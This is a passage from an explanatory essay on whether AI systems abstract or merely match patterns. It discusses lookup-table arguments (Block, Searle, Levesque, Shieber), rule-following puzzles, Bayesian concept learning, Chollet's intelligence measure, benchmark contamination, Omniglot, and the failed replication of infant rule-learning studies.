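The machine's recordings eventually run out, a weakness that seems to set it apart from people. Block replies that people run out too, because nobody could keep up a conversation for 500 years. One could reply that people could go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never died or lost interest. But a behaviourist cannot use that to define intelligence, because it describes the mechanisms behind their conversation.

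### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle describes a similar case but draws a much stronger conclusion. He argues most directly against the claim that programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale understood stories. Given a story in which a man stormed out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger was burnt, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it, although this wasn't in the story. The program used stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

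Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of writing in Chinese, a language he does not know. He follows rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside regard the batches as background information, a story and some questions. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. He concludes that a computer following the same rules would not understand them either, since it would have nothing that he lacks.

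According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that if he memorised the rules and symbols and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him, and he still would not understand a word of Chinese.

A defender of the systems reply can say that the man now contains a second system, separate from the one that understands English. Searle objects that the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese system knows only which squiggle follows which. He also objects that the only reason to credit the Chinese system with understanding is that it gives the right outputs, and whether right outputs are enough is what is in dispute.

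Searle has a point about the burden of proof, but his answer is not decisive. A person could carry out a chess program by hand, with the positions coded as numbers, and beat strong players without knowing what the numbers stood for. That ignorance would not show that the program lacked a method for choosing good moves. Likewise, Searle's failure to notice any understanding of Chinese does not settle what the procedure he memorised amounts to.

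Block and Searle disagree about what a better program would achieve. Block objects to his machine because it works by simple retrieval. He says that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, even if a person carries out the manipulations. Searle argues that no formal principles, however sophisticated, are sufficient for understanding, because a person could follow them without understanding anything. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines, but he denies that anything thinks merely because it runs the right program.

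Block's argument therefore bears directly on the difference between pattern matching and abstraction. Searle's argument, like Leibniz's about the mill, does not distinguish the two. For Searle, neither LOOK-UP nor EQUATION understands falling objects, because both are programs, even though only EQUATION uses the law. Whether understanding also requires consciousness or a connection between symbols and things is a separate question.

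### Adding by the book

Searle says little about his rule book or how large it would have to be. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque argues that this omission makes the story seem more plausible than it is. He replaces conversation with a task simple enough to analyse completely.

A man in a room who cannot add is given lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and he always returns the correct sum by looking it up instead of adding. His first book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. He uses the first number to choose a chapter, the second to choose a section, and so on until he reaches an entry of up to 12 digits, which he copies out.

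Each of the 20 numbers has 10¹⁰ possible values, so the book needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Levesque allows for 10¹⁰⁰, and even then each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ entries. A partial book would not help, because with 10²⁰ entries, which Levesque puts at the limit of what people could build, it would have a one in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

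A second book achieves the same result in a few pages. It contains a 100-entry table of the sums of all pairs of single digits. The man starts with the rightmost column and uses the table to add its twenty digits one at a time to a running total of up to three digits. He writes down the last digit of the total, carries the rest to the next column and repeats the process. Each of the 200 digits takes three uses of the table, so he consults it 600 times. Levesque maintains that someone who memorised this book would have learned to add, even if they had never heard of addition and did not know that the symbols stood for numbers.

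The second book's table is small, but Levesque shows that a book with a much larger table can also count as adding. A third book could store the 10,000 sums of all pairs of two-digit numbers, with instructions to work through the columns two at a time. A fourth could store the 10²⁰ sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers, with instructions to add the twenty numbers one after another and extra instructions for the carries. He regards these as unusual ways of adding, in base 100 and base 10¹⁰ instead of base 10. But someone who used the fourth book's table only to answer questions about two ten-digit numbers would not be adding, because each answer would take a single step.

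The same table can therefore serve as a list of answers or as part of a general method. Levesque distinguishes the two by whether the procedure extends easily to other cases. The few pages of the second book need hardly any changes to cover longer lists and longer numbers, whereas the first book would need vastly more entries. People who can multiply also rely on a memorised table of single-digit products, so finding stored answers in a system does not show that it lacks a rule.

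Levesque then argues that conversation in Chinese is far more complex than adding twenty numbers. If no book that could exist would let a man produce the sums without learning to add, we have no reason to think that any book would let him produce the conversation without learning Chinese. Levesque takes this to refute Searle's answer to the systems reply.

The argument works well against the idea that the man merely looks things up. It is weaker against Searle, who can accept that the man has learned a method of adding and still deny that he knows what the numerals mean. Knowing how to add may be nothing more than having a suitable procedure. Searle claims that understanding a language takes more than that, and an example from arithmetic cannot show that he is wrong.

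### How the table grows

Block had already considered the problem of size. He started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and arbitrarily assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. The tree needs only one reply to each remark, so only the interrogator's 50 sentences create new branches, which reduces the number to about 10⁷⁵⁰.

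These numbers come from the table's exponential growth. If the interrogator can choose among b remarks at each turn, a tree that covers n turns needs about bⁿ branches, so each extra turn multiplies its size by b. This growth soon outpaces any improvement in storage. A program that works out its replies need not grow this way, because it can apply the same procedure at every turn and only has to remember a little more of the conversation.

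The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) makes a more careful count in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He limits each of the interrogator's messages to 500 characters and 85 words, nearly all from a list of the 10,000 most common. That still allows about 10³⁶⁷ different messages. The observable universe contains about 10¹⁸⁵ Planck volumes, the smallest volumes with a clear meaning in physics, so it couldn't hold a reply to every possible message even with one reply in each Planck volume. A lookup tree for the whole hour of conversation would need about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ branching points.

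Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, turns the calculation round and asks how long a test such a machine could pass. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries 5 bits of information, which is a deliberately low figure. The conversation then carries β = 16.7 bits a second, and about 2 to the power βt different conversations are possible in t seconds. A spherical store of radius r holds αr³ bits, where α is the capacity of a sphere with a radius of one light-second. If the store needs at least one bit for each conversation, the longest test it can support is

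t = log₂(αr³) / β

Shieber generously assumes that every Planck volume in the universe can hold one bit. This gives a store of about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 610, which limits the table to a test of 37 seconds. A universe with ten times the radius would add only 0.6 seconds. But most of this store would be useless, because signals from distant entries would arrive long after the conversation ended. When Shieber allows for the speed of light, the limit falls to 27 seconds, or about 90 words. For a store with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre, the limit is less than six seconds.

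The same arithmetic applies to language models. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. On Shieber's figures, that is less than one bit for each possible nine-word conversation. Language models can hold conversations of thousands of words, so they cannot be looking up their replies in a table of complete conversations.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses the exponential growth to assess claims that people can pass some test that no computer could ever pass. Any realistic test exchanges a limited amount of information, for which he allows a generous 10²⁰ bits. A finite table could therefore list every possible history of the exchange and what a given person would do next. So nobody can show that passing is impossible in principle for a computer. A sceptic must instead argue that every program able to pass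 would need exponentially large resources. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this, and no prospect of proving it with present methods.

He also describes how Searle's critics argue from the difference in size. They think Searle's story encourages readers to picture something like a giant table, which would understand nothing. They say that to explain how a compact, efficient program could converse equally well, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds the reply very interesting but hesitates to endorse it. It would mean that two systems could behave identically but only one have a mind, because the other was exponentially larger.

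### A table made from a program

McDermott accepts that the table could not exist, but denies that it would be a trivial mechanism if it did. He supposes, as many cognitive scientists do, that a program could model a human mind, leaving aside the question of conscious experience. One such program models Aunt Bertha. It stores her beliefs, reads a remark, works out a reply, updates the beliefs and waits for the next remark.

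Programmers often make software faster by doing some of the work in advance. McDermott imagines taking this to an extreme. A computer runs the model on every possible first remark and records the reply and Bertha's new beliefs. It then does the same for every possible second remark, and continues until it has covered the whole hour. The result is Block's table, built without anyone having to write the conversations. No step changed any of the replies, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which the program could have stopped being intelligent. He concludes that if the original program had mental states, the table has them too.

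He thinks people find the table stupid because they imagine a person looking things up in it. The lookup procedure is trivial, but he argues that we should compare a person with the whole table. This resembles the systems reply to Searle.

McDermott shows that a table can contain the results of a lot of intelligent processing. He does not show that the table itself is intelligent, because small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose someone ran EQUATION for every hundredth of a second up to ten seconds, stored the 1,000 results and deleted the formula. The answers to those 1,000 questions would not change at any stage, but the formula could no longer be used to answer a question about 12 seconds.

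One of McDermott's examples shows a similar loss. The program's beliefs include an entry for the name of Bertha's husband, Herb. Changing that entry to "Frank" would change every later answer that depends on it. The finished table has no such entry. Instead, "Herb" appears in an enormous number of separate replies, and an editor would have to change each one. The program and the table would therefore respond differently to this change, even though they would give identical replies in any hour-long conversation.

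McDermott recognises that the beliefs disappear as separate items. He says that any fact about what the table believes amounts to a vast list of how it would reply. A behaviourist thinks a belief is nothing more than that. But Block's argument is against behaviourism, so someone who agrees with him can accept the whole account of how the table came about and still regard its replies as echoes of the program that generated them.

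### What limits on size can rule out

Block's main answer to the objection about size is that his machine needs only to be logically possible. The behaviourist offers an account of what intelligence is, and one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute such an account. The behaviourist could add that an intelligent system must produce its replies without an exponential search or an exponentially large store. Block welcomes this condition because it concerns what happens inside the system, so anyone who adopts it has accepted that behaviour alone is not enough for intelligence.

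Shieber concedes that Block is right in principle, but argues that a conversation can provide overwhelming evidence that the extra condition holds. He compares the Turing test to an interactive proof, a method in computer science by which a questioner becomes almost certain of a claim by asking unpredictable questions. A small chance of error always remains, but it makes no practical difference. If a system of ordinary size replies sensibly for an hour to whatever the questioner thinks of, it is not retrieving stored conversations.

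So behaviour can reveal something about the process behind it. An examiner who knows roughly how much a system can store, and how many different questions it could have answered, can sometimes rule out pure lookup without inspecting its internals. This works only if there are far more possible questions than the system could store answers to, which was not the case for the 1,000 falling times.

Even if a system is not a pure lookup table, there are several possibilities between a table and a general rule. Block suggested a machine with a fairly small number of stored conversations and a set of tricks like ELIZA's, which might do as well as an ordinary person who gets bored or misreads questions. McDermott objected in 2013 that nobody had come close to building one, and that some of the "tricks" would turn out to be serious solutions to problems of language and knowledge. This is a fair reply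 to anyone who assumes that a few more tricks would be enough, but it does not show that a very large collection could not work.

Levesque's argument also leaves out methods that take numbers apart and give correct answers nearly all the time, but don't work for every list. He argues that once a complete table is ruled out, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, process the pieces and put the results together, and that any such method which works for all lists is addition.

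A complete table of the sums of two ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰ entries. Suppose a system instead works out each digit of the answer from that digit's own column and the three columns to its right, and assumes that nothing carries over from further away. Those four columns contain eight digits, so a table covering every combination would have 100 million entries and fit on a phone. The system would go wrong only when three neighbouring columns each add up to 9 and a carry arrives from the right. For randomly chosen numbers, about 99.7% of its answers would be correct.

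This system can answer questions that nobody has asked before. It stores no sums of ten-digit numbers, so limits on storage cannot rule it out, and a few hundred random questions might not expose it. But it adds 5,555,555,555 and 4,444,444,445 to get 9,999,990,000 instead of 10,000,000,000, because the carry has to travel through nine columns. With numbers of a thousand digits, more than a third of its answers would be wrong. The method taught in school would get them all right with a table of 100 entries.

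## What does learning from few examples prove?

The four-column method of adding, which ignores distant carries, gives the right answer so often that a short list of its answers usually fits ordinary addition too. More generally, infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples. A learner who picks the intended rule after three or four examples must therefore have relied on something besides the examples. Whether quick learning is a sign of insight depends on what that was and how the learner acquired it.

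### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show how little examples settle by themselves. A thing is grue if it is green and observed before a certain date, say 1 January 2036, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Suppose jewellers have examined 10,000 emeralds and found them all green. All 10,000 are also grue, so the rules "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" fit every case equally well, but they predict different colours for the first emerald mined in 2036.

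Goodman argued that we can't dismiss grue just because its definition mentions a date. He paired it with "bleen", which means blue if observed before 2036, and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with these words would define green as "grue if observed before 2036, and otherwise bleen", so for them green would be the word whose definition mentions a date. Measuring simplicity by program length has the same problem, since the choice of language determines which rule is short. Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that people have already used in many successful predictions. This may be good advice, but it relies on the history of the people making the prediction and not on the emeralds.

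Goodman used a date, but any condition that stayed the same throughout the examples would work, such as the strength of gravity in a record of falls on Earth.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's example, from his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, is about a rule that someone already seems to follow. Suppose that a person has never added a number as large as 57. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives Kripke's definition of a second operation, "quus":

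x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus give the same answer for all 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56. The person now sees 68 + 57 for the first time and answers 125. A sceptic objects that the person has always meant quus by "plus", and so should answer 5.

The sceptic accepts the person's arithmetic and allows them complete knowledge of everything they have ever done or thought. He asks which of these facts makes plus, rather than quus, the rule they were following. Past answers don't, because they fit both rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains why Kripke thinks other candidates fail too. The person may have learned a general instruction for adding, but the sceptic can reinterpret its words as he reinterpreted "plus". The person may be disposed to give the sum whenever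 anyone asks, but some numbers are too long for anyone to add, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. Kripke also rejects an appeal to simplicity, which can help someone choose between two hypotheses about a fact, because the sceptic denies that there is any such fact here.

Goodman's puzzle is about which prediction to draw from the examples, while Kripke's would remain even if an examiner had a record of every answer the person ever gave. In practice, an examiner can detect the original quus by asking for 68 + 57, and many of its relatives, including the four-column method, with other well-chosen sums, though each question rules out only some of the alternatives.

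Kripke called the sceptic's proposal "absolutely wild", but we can accept this limited conclusion about tests without believing the proposal. His argument applies to both people and machines, so it gives no reason to trust people more. In the solution he attributes to Wittgenstein, a community may say that someone means addition by "plus" if the person's answers agree with everyone else's in enough cases. Dr Benchmark would accept this solution more readily than Dr Decode.

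### The number game

People rarely worry about grue or quus, because some rules seem much more likely to them than others before they see any examples. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) describe two learners who are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid. One guesses that "3,4 -> 5" is also valid, since its numbers run in order too. The other guesses "3,4 -> 3", which shares more characters with the original. The example fits both guesses, and the learners differ only in their priors.

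Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, studied people's priors with a game in which a hidden program accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100. Eight participants saw one or more numbers that the program accepted, then rated how likely it was to accept each of 30 others. After seeing only the number 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 a little above 9 and 17 a little above 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no obvious rule, they gave lower ratings to numbers farther from the examples.

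Tenenbaum explains all three patterns with Bayes's rule, which combines a prior with evidence. If the examples are random draws from the numbers that the program accepts, the probability of a candidate rule h after n examples X is

p(h | X) ∝ p(h) × (1/|h|)ⁿ

Here p(h) is the rule's prior probability, |h| is how many numbers it covers, and ∝ means "is proportional to". A rule that leaves out any of the examples gets a probability of zero.

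"Powers of two up to 100" covers six numbers, excluding 1, and "even numbers up to 100" covers fifty. The chance of drawing 16 at random is therefore 1/6 under the first rule and 1/50 under the second, as the Gureckis Lab calculates in its teaching materials. Each example that fits both rules favours the narrower one by 50/6, or about 8.3 to 1, so four examples favour it by about 4,800 to 1 before priors are considered. If the program accepted all even numbers, four random draws would be very unlikely to all be powers of two. Even someone who initially thought even numbers 1,000 times likelier would end up preferring powers of two by nearly 5 to 1.

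The prior is still essential. Tenenbaum mentions a rival rule, "all powers of two, except 32 or 4", which covers only four numbers. By the same arithmetic, the examples favour it over the full set of powers by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. Those four numbers are the ones participants saw, so this rule is a lookup table of the examples. No rule that fits the examples can cover fewer numbers, so the size of the rules never counts against pure memorising, and only a prior can. Tenenbaum's model chooses among 5,083 rules based on familiar mathematical properties and ranges of consecutive numbers, and the rule with the two exceptions is not one of them.

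More examples would eventually help rule out the rival. If the program accepts all six powers, ten further draws have less than a 2% chance of including neither 4 nor 32. With only four examples, though, the prior is the main reason for rejecting the rival.

The calculation also depends on how the examples were chosen. Suppose someone had picked numbers at random from 1 to 100 and tested each one on the program. Drawing 16, 8, 2 and 64 and having all four accepted would then be equally probable under both rules, because the draws would no longer depend on which numbers the program accepts. Learners who see the same four numbers can therefore be right to draw different conclusions if they have different beliefs about where the numbers came from.

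To rate a new number, the model adds up the probabilities of all the rules that cover it. When many rules remain plausible, as they do after 16 alone, the ratings vary gradually and look like judgements of similarity. When one rule is much more probable than the others, the ratings look all-or-none. The model's predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the participants' ratings, compared with 74% for a version that only counted shared features and 47% for a version that always chose the narrowest rule.

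Tenenbaum concludes that rules and similarity are two ends of a continuum, though he allows that the brain may approximate the calculation with separate processes. If he is right, a sudden change from graded to all-or-none answers does not prove that a learner has switched from pattern matching to abstraction, because the same calculation produces both kinds of answer. The model also selected "powers of two" from a list its designer had supplied, which is a smaller achievement than arriving at the idea of a power.

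### Where the prior came from

A learner that finds the right rule from few examples must have a prior that suits the task, but its success does not show how the prior arose. Suppose three players all answer "powers of two" after seeing the same four numbers. The first is a mathematician who knows many properties of numbers and considers which would explain the examples. The second has an inborn preference for doubling, which evolution favoured for some unrelated reason. The third has played ten million rounds of the game, in which powers of two came up constantly. An examiner who saw only this round could not tell the players apart, and only the first clearly has the kind of insight people usually have in mind when quick learning impresses them.

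Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, built a system that infers rules from example numbers, using a prior whose source is known. Given the examples, a language model generates up to about 100 candidate rules in English. The system translates each rule into a short program that lists the numbers it covers, then weighs the candidates using Bayes's theorem. With a prior fitted to people's ratings, the system predicted other human ratings very closely. It generalises as people do partly because Ellis tuned it to their ratings.

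He also had GPT-4 play the game directly, and its judgements were very different from people's. Ellis points out that these judgements aren't wrong, since there is no correct answer to whether 30 belongs with 60. But they show that two players can both answer sensibly with different priors. So when a system fails to learn what people learn from the same few examples, the reason may be that its prior favours a different kind of rule.

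A prior can also come from practice at learning itself. In meta-learning, a network trains on many small learning problems so that it gets better at solving similar new ones from a few examples. Griffiths and colleagues report that networks trained this way have learned simple artificial languages from small samples, which researchers had often thought required built-in symbols. The networks learn a new language quickly, but only after a great deal of practice on related ones.

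Quick learning still shows that the learner has some way to use new examples, which a mere store of answers lacks. It is easy to supply a prior that suits one game, but much harder to supply one that suits hundreds of unforeseen tasks. A better test therefore has to cover many tasks and take account of what the learner started with.

### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, tried to put this into a formula. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skill, over some range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. He objects to measuring skill alone because developers can "buy" as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. Slightly rearranged, his formula is

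I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E)]

For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value the person measuring places on solving it. C is a curriculum, one possible course of training that brings the learner to that level, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum Σ covers all such curricula, so a learner who succeeds only sometimes gets a lower score.

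The other three terms use the complexity measure that Chaitin helped develop. S is the shortest program that solves the task, and H(S) is its length in bits. H(S | L) is the number of bits needed to produce S given L, the learner before training.

- Priors, P, are the share of the solution that the learner starts with: P = [H(S) − H(S | L)] / H(S).
- Experience, E, is the relevant new information that the learner receives in training, added up over every step and divided by H(S). Information that the learner fails to absorb counts again when it comes round again.
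- Generalisation difficulty, GD, is the share of the solution still missing from the learner's starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training cases: GD = H(S | T, L) / H(S), where T is that program.

Suppose a solution is 1,000 bits long. One learner starts with 100 of them and absorbs the other 900 the first time it sees them, so P is 0.1 and E is 0.9. If GD is 0.6, the ratio is 0.6. A slower learner with the same start has to see the 900 bits ten times, which raises E to 9 and lowers the ratio to about 0.07. A third learner starts with 800 bits and absorbs the other 200 at once. Since only 200 bits were missing, neither GD nor the ratio can exceed 0.2. The third learner would need the fewest examples, yet it scores lower than the first.

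The formula measures efficiency, not abstraction. Chollet gives an example in which storing cases beats a short rule. A learner sees two points, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both but mislabels a third point, −0.1, which is true. A program that stores the two points and copies the label of the nearer one gets the third right. In the terms used here, that program is matching patterns, yet it generalises better than the rule on this small task.

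Chollet offers his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that efficiency in acquiring skill captures everything people intuitively mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one manifestation of intelligence. The definition is also hard to apply because no program can calculate H in general, so Chollet recommends comparing only systems with similar priors and listing the priors that a test assumes. ARC is meant to require only what people know from birth or very early in life about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

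### How much has a trained model already seen?

The examples in a language model's prompt are a tiny part of the data it has learned from. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that large models train on trillions of words or pieces of words, and that a human learner needs 10 million to 100 million words. Even one trillion is 10,000 times the higher human figure.

The total amount of training data matters less than how much of it bears on the task. A model might be trained on a trillion words about cooking without getting any better at coloured grids. Chollet's formula accounts for this, since P counts only information that shortens the solution. But applying the formula requires knowing what the training data contained and what the model retained, and outsiders usually know neither.

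ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how developers can prepare a model extensively for a test even when its questions are secret. A developer can have a model write new puzzles in the style of the public ones, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeated over millions of puzzles, this could cover the range of possible questions so densely that the test would require little new reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC, perhaps unintentionally. As one piece of evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3, given grids of plain numbers, referred in its reasoning to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are ARC's colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This is good evidence that the model's training included ARC material, but it doesn't show that the training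 included that particular puzzle, or that the model solved it by matching it to similar ones.

Defenders of the models can reply that people don't start from nothing either, so if earlier exposure disqualified a learner, no human would count as learning from a few examples. An adult who solves a grid puzzle in half a minute has a brain with a long evolutionary history and had a childhood full of objects, drawings and games. Word counts leave most of this out. A ten-year-old who has been awake for 12 hours a day has spent about 158 million seconds looking at the world.

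Chollet argues that people cannot have inherited much knowledge specific to modern tasks, because evolution passes on information very slowly, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time. The genome's limited capacity supports his argument. Its roughly 3 billion letters can hold at most about 6 billion bits, and a model with a trillion 16-bit weights has more than 2,000 times that capacity. A training set could also easily contain hints about a puzzle format from 2019, which no gene could.

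The reply that people also had training, in childhood, is harder to dismiss. Chollet separates knowledge, which a fair test should control for, from strategies for learning, which he regards as part of intelligence itself, though he admits that the boundary is fluid. A tester should discount the thousands of facts about grids that a model may have learned in training, but if the model also learned how to look for a rule, it should get the same credit as a person who learned that at school. Training on millions of similar puzzles probably teaches some of both, and a tester can't tell from the score alone how much of each.

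### Learning a character from one example

One way to deal with earlier exposure is to vary it and compare the results. Researchers have done this with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets that Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum used in a 2015 study. In its main test, a person or program sees one example of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 that someone else drew from the same alphabet.

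The program, Bayesian Program Learning, represents each character as a procedure for drawing it, made up of strokes, parts of strokes and the relations between them. Given a new character, it searches for a procedure that would produce the image, and can then rerun that procedure to draw another example. Its designers built in some general assumptions about pen strokes, and it learned others from 964 characters in 30 other alphabets and records of how people drew them.

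*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) gives the program's error rate as 3.3%, against at most 4.5% for people and 13.5% for a simple neural network. The program could also draw new examples of a character. Judges who tried to tell its drawings from people's were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and only 3 of the 48 judges did reliably better than chance. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls this test a "visual Turing Test", the name its inventors gave it.

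The most informative test reduced the background training to five alphabets, which is closer to what most people know. The program's error rate hardly changed, at 4.0% and 4.3% for two different sets of five. A neural network's error rate rose from 13.7% with 30 alphabets to about 30% with five. The network's quick learning depended heavily on the number of alphabets it had already seen, which a single test with 30 would not have shown. The program needed less exposure because it also relied on a prior, built in by its designers rather than learned, that characters consist of strokes.

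Networks soon reached much lower error rates, though often on an easier task. Many researchers used characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart, and quadrupled the background set by rotating every character. One network reached a 1.5% error rate on the original kind of task, but it was trained with added rotated and distorted characters. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) notes that the 2015 program had held the record for the hardest version without such additions.

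*Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) found that diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, also came closer to human drawings from one example than earlier networks did. The models still relied on different features from people, who paid attention to fewer and more local parts of a drawing. In *Classifying the Unknown*, Simon, Mocaer and colleagues (2025) present a model that reads sequences of characters from scripts outside its training after seeing very few examples, with no retraining. They had already trained it to learn from examples, using generated data in which the examples varied in how informative they were.

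Large general models have not always shared this success. *KamonBench* (2026) tested how well people and models learn the system behind Japanese family crests, which combine a motif with containers and operations such as repetition. In one task, models saw a few examples and had to write formal descriptions of new crests. Claude got none right and GPT got one, although both sometimes named individual parts correctly and may have seen crests on the web. In a separate task, people and models learned the names and operations from a short tutorial. Every human participant did at least as well as Claude, but the best model beat 56% of them. The two participants who made no mistakes had both reported knowing nothing about crests, while a third who reported some knowledge made ten. The first two probably relied on something more general than familiarity with crests, such as a lifetime of seeing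 shapes inside other shapes.

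## How have psychologists told rule learning from judging by similarity?

A learner can get new cases right by applying a rule or by comparing them with cases it remembers. To find out which, psychologists look for cases where the two methods give different answers. In 1989 Lance Rips asked people to imagine a round object midway in size between the largest possible US quarter and the smallest possible pizza. Those asked about similarity tended to say it was more like a quarter, while those asked what it was tended to say a pizza, because pizzas vary in size and quarters don't. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the study in 1994 and found that this difference depended on having participants think aloud, so the same people may use either method depending on how they are asked.

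### Infants and invented sentences

A study of seven-month-olds became famous partly because infants, unlike adults, can't make up a rule afterwards to explain an answer they reached in some other way. Marcus, Vijayan and colleagues (1999) played each infant about two minutes of artificial speech made of three-syllable sentences. Some infants heard only the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga", and others heard only ABB, as in "ga ti ti". All the infants then heard sentences made of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Each test sentence repeated from a speaker behind a flashing light until the infant looked away or 15 seconds had passed.

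Every test syllable was new, so an infant who had memorised the sentences, or had learned which syllables tend to follow which, had no reason to treat the two patterns differently. Yet 15 of the 16 infants looked longer when they heard the unfamiliar pattern, for 9.0 seconds on average against 6.3 for the familiar one.

The researchers then tested two simpler explanations. Some training sentences shared a sequence of consonant types with the test sentences, so a second experiment used syllables without this clue. Again, 15 of 16 infants looked longer for the unfamiliar pattern. Infants could also have told ABB from ABA because only ABB contains an immediate repetition, so a third experiment compared ABB with AAB, which both contain one. All 16 infants looked longer for the unfamiliar pattern. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants extract "algebra-like rules", or relations between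 placeholders that any item can fill, such as "the first item is the same as the third".

They also reported that a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and predicts the next, could not tell the patterns apart. Training changed its weights for each syllable separately, so nothing it learned about "ga" carried over to "wo".

#### Where does sameness come from?

Neural network researchers soon built networks that did better. Alhama and Zuidema (2019), in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, describe about ten of them and find most unconvincing as accounts of how the infants learned. Altmann and Dienes (1999), for example, let their network keep learning during the test, with some of its weights fixed. Marcus objected that the network's strongest prediction switched back and forth between the two patterns.

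Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman first trained a network on 120 syllables to detect whether each syllable was the same as the one before. They then trained it on ABA and ABB sentences, giving the correct pattern for each. Its output was below 0.01 for new ABA sentences, and 0.85 and 0.62 for two new ABB sentences, for which the right answer was 1. Marcus replied that the rule was in the training signal, since whatever supplied the right answers had to check whether two syllables matched. Seidenberg and Elman answered in *Networks are not ‘hidden rules’* (1999) that feedback based on a rule does not put a rule into the network.

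They are right about that. The entries in a table of falling times also follow a law that the table doesn't contain. But the infants heard only one pattern and nobody corrected them, so the simulation shows what a network can learn from training unlike theirs.

Other modellers gave their networks a component that detects repetition. These networks could distinguish the patterns, but Alhama and Zuidema point out that this assumes infants are born with such a detector or have already acquired one. An infant whose detector registered only whether the last two syllables matched could have passed all three experiments by tracking how often sentences ended in a repeat. That would be statistical learning, which Marcus and his critics agreed infants can do.

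It would also be abstraction as defined here, because "the last two are the same" applies to syllables that sound nothing like those in training. But the two sides were mostly arguing about whether the brain needs variables like those in algebra to represent such a relation, which looking times could not have settled.

#### The effect fails to replicate

The result itself is now in doubt. In *Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants* (2022), Geambașu, Spit and colleagues repeated the study with the original recordings and 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories. The infants looked equally long for both patterns.

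In *ManyBabies 3*, Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) then tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months in 30 laboratories and analysed the results of 650. They used new syllables that infants from many language backgrounds could tell apart. The data were about 30 times more probable if the infants had no preference than if they had one, and 30 of the 31 samples showed no significant effect. Neither age nor the method of measuring attention made a difference. In simulations run beforehand, 400 infants were enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations 93% of the time. The original effects were much larger, between 0.76 and 1.19 standard deviations.

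The new syllables might have been harder to learn from, but this can't explain the Dutch result. *Stability in Infant Rule-Learning?* reports that 86 of the infants took the test twice, six months apart, and again showed no evidence of rule learning.

*The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, a meta-analysis by Rabagliati and colleagues, provides evidence on the other side. It pooled earlier studies with many kinds of stimuli. Visser and colleagues give its average effect as 0.25 standard deviations, much smaller than the 1999 effect but above zero. The meta-analysis also found almost no advantage for patterns with adjacent repetitions, which counts against the idea that infants merely detect an immediate repeat. But Geambașu and colleagues point out that it found signs of publication bias. It included some unpublished studies, though other failed experiments may still be missing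 from the average.

Researchers have also measured blood flow in infants' brains while the infants listened to patterns with and without repetition. *Brain responses to repetition-based rule-learning do not exhibit sex differences* combines seven such studies and treats the similar responses of boys and girls, at birth and at six months, as a sign that rule learning is robust. That similarity would fit a simple sensitivity to repetition just as well.

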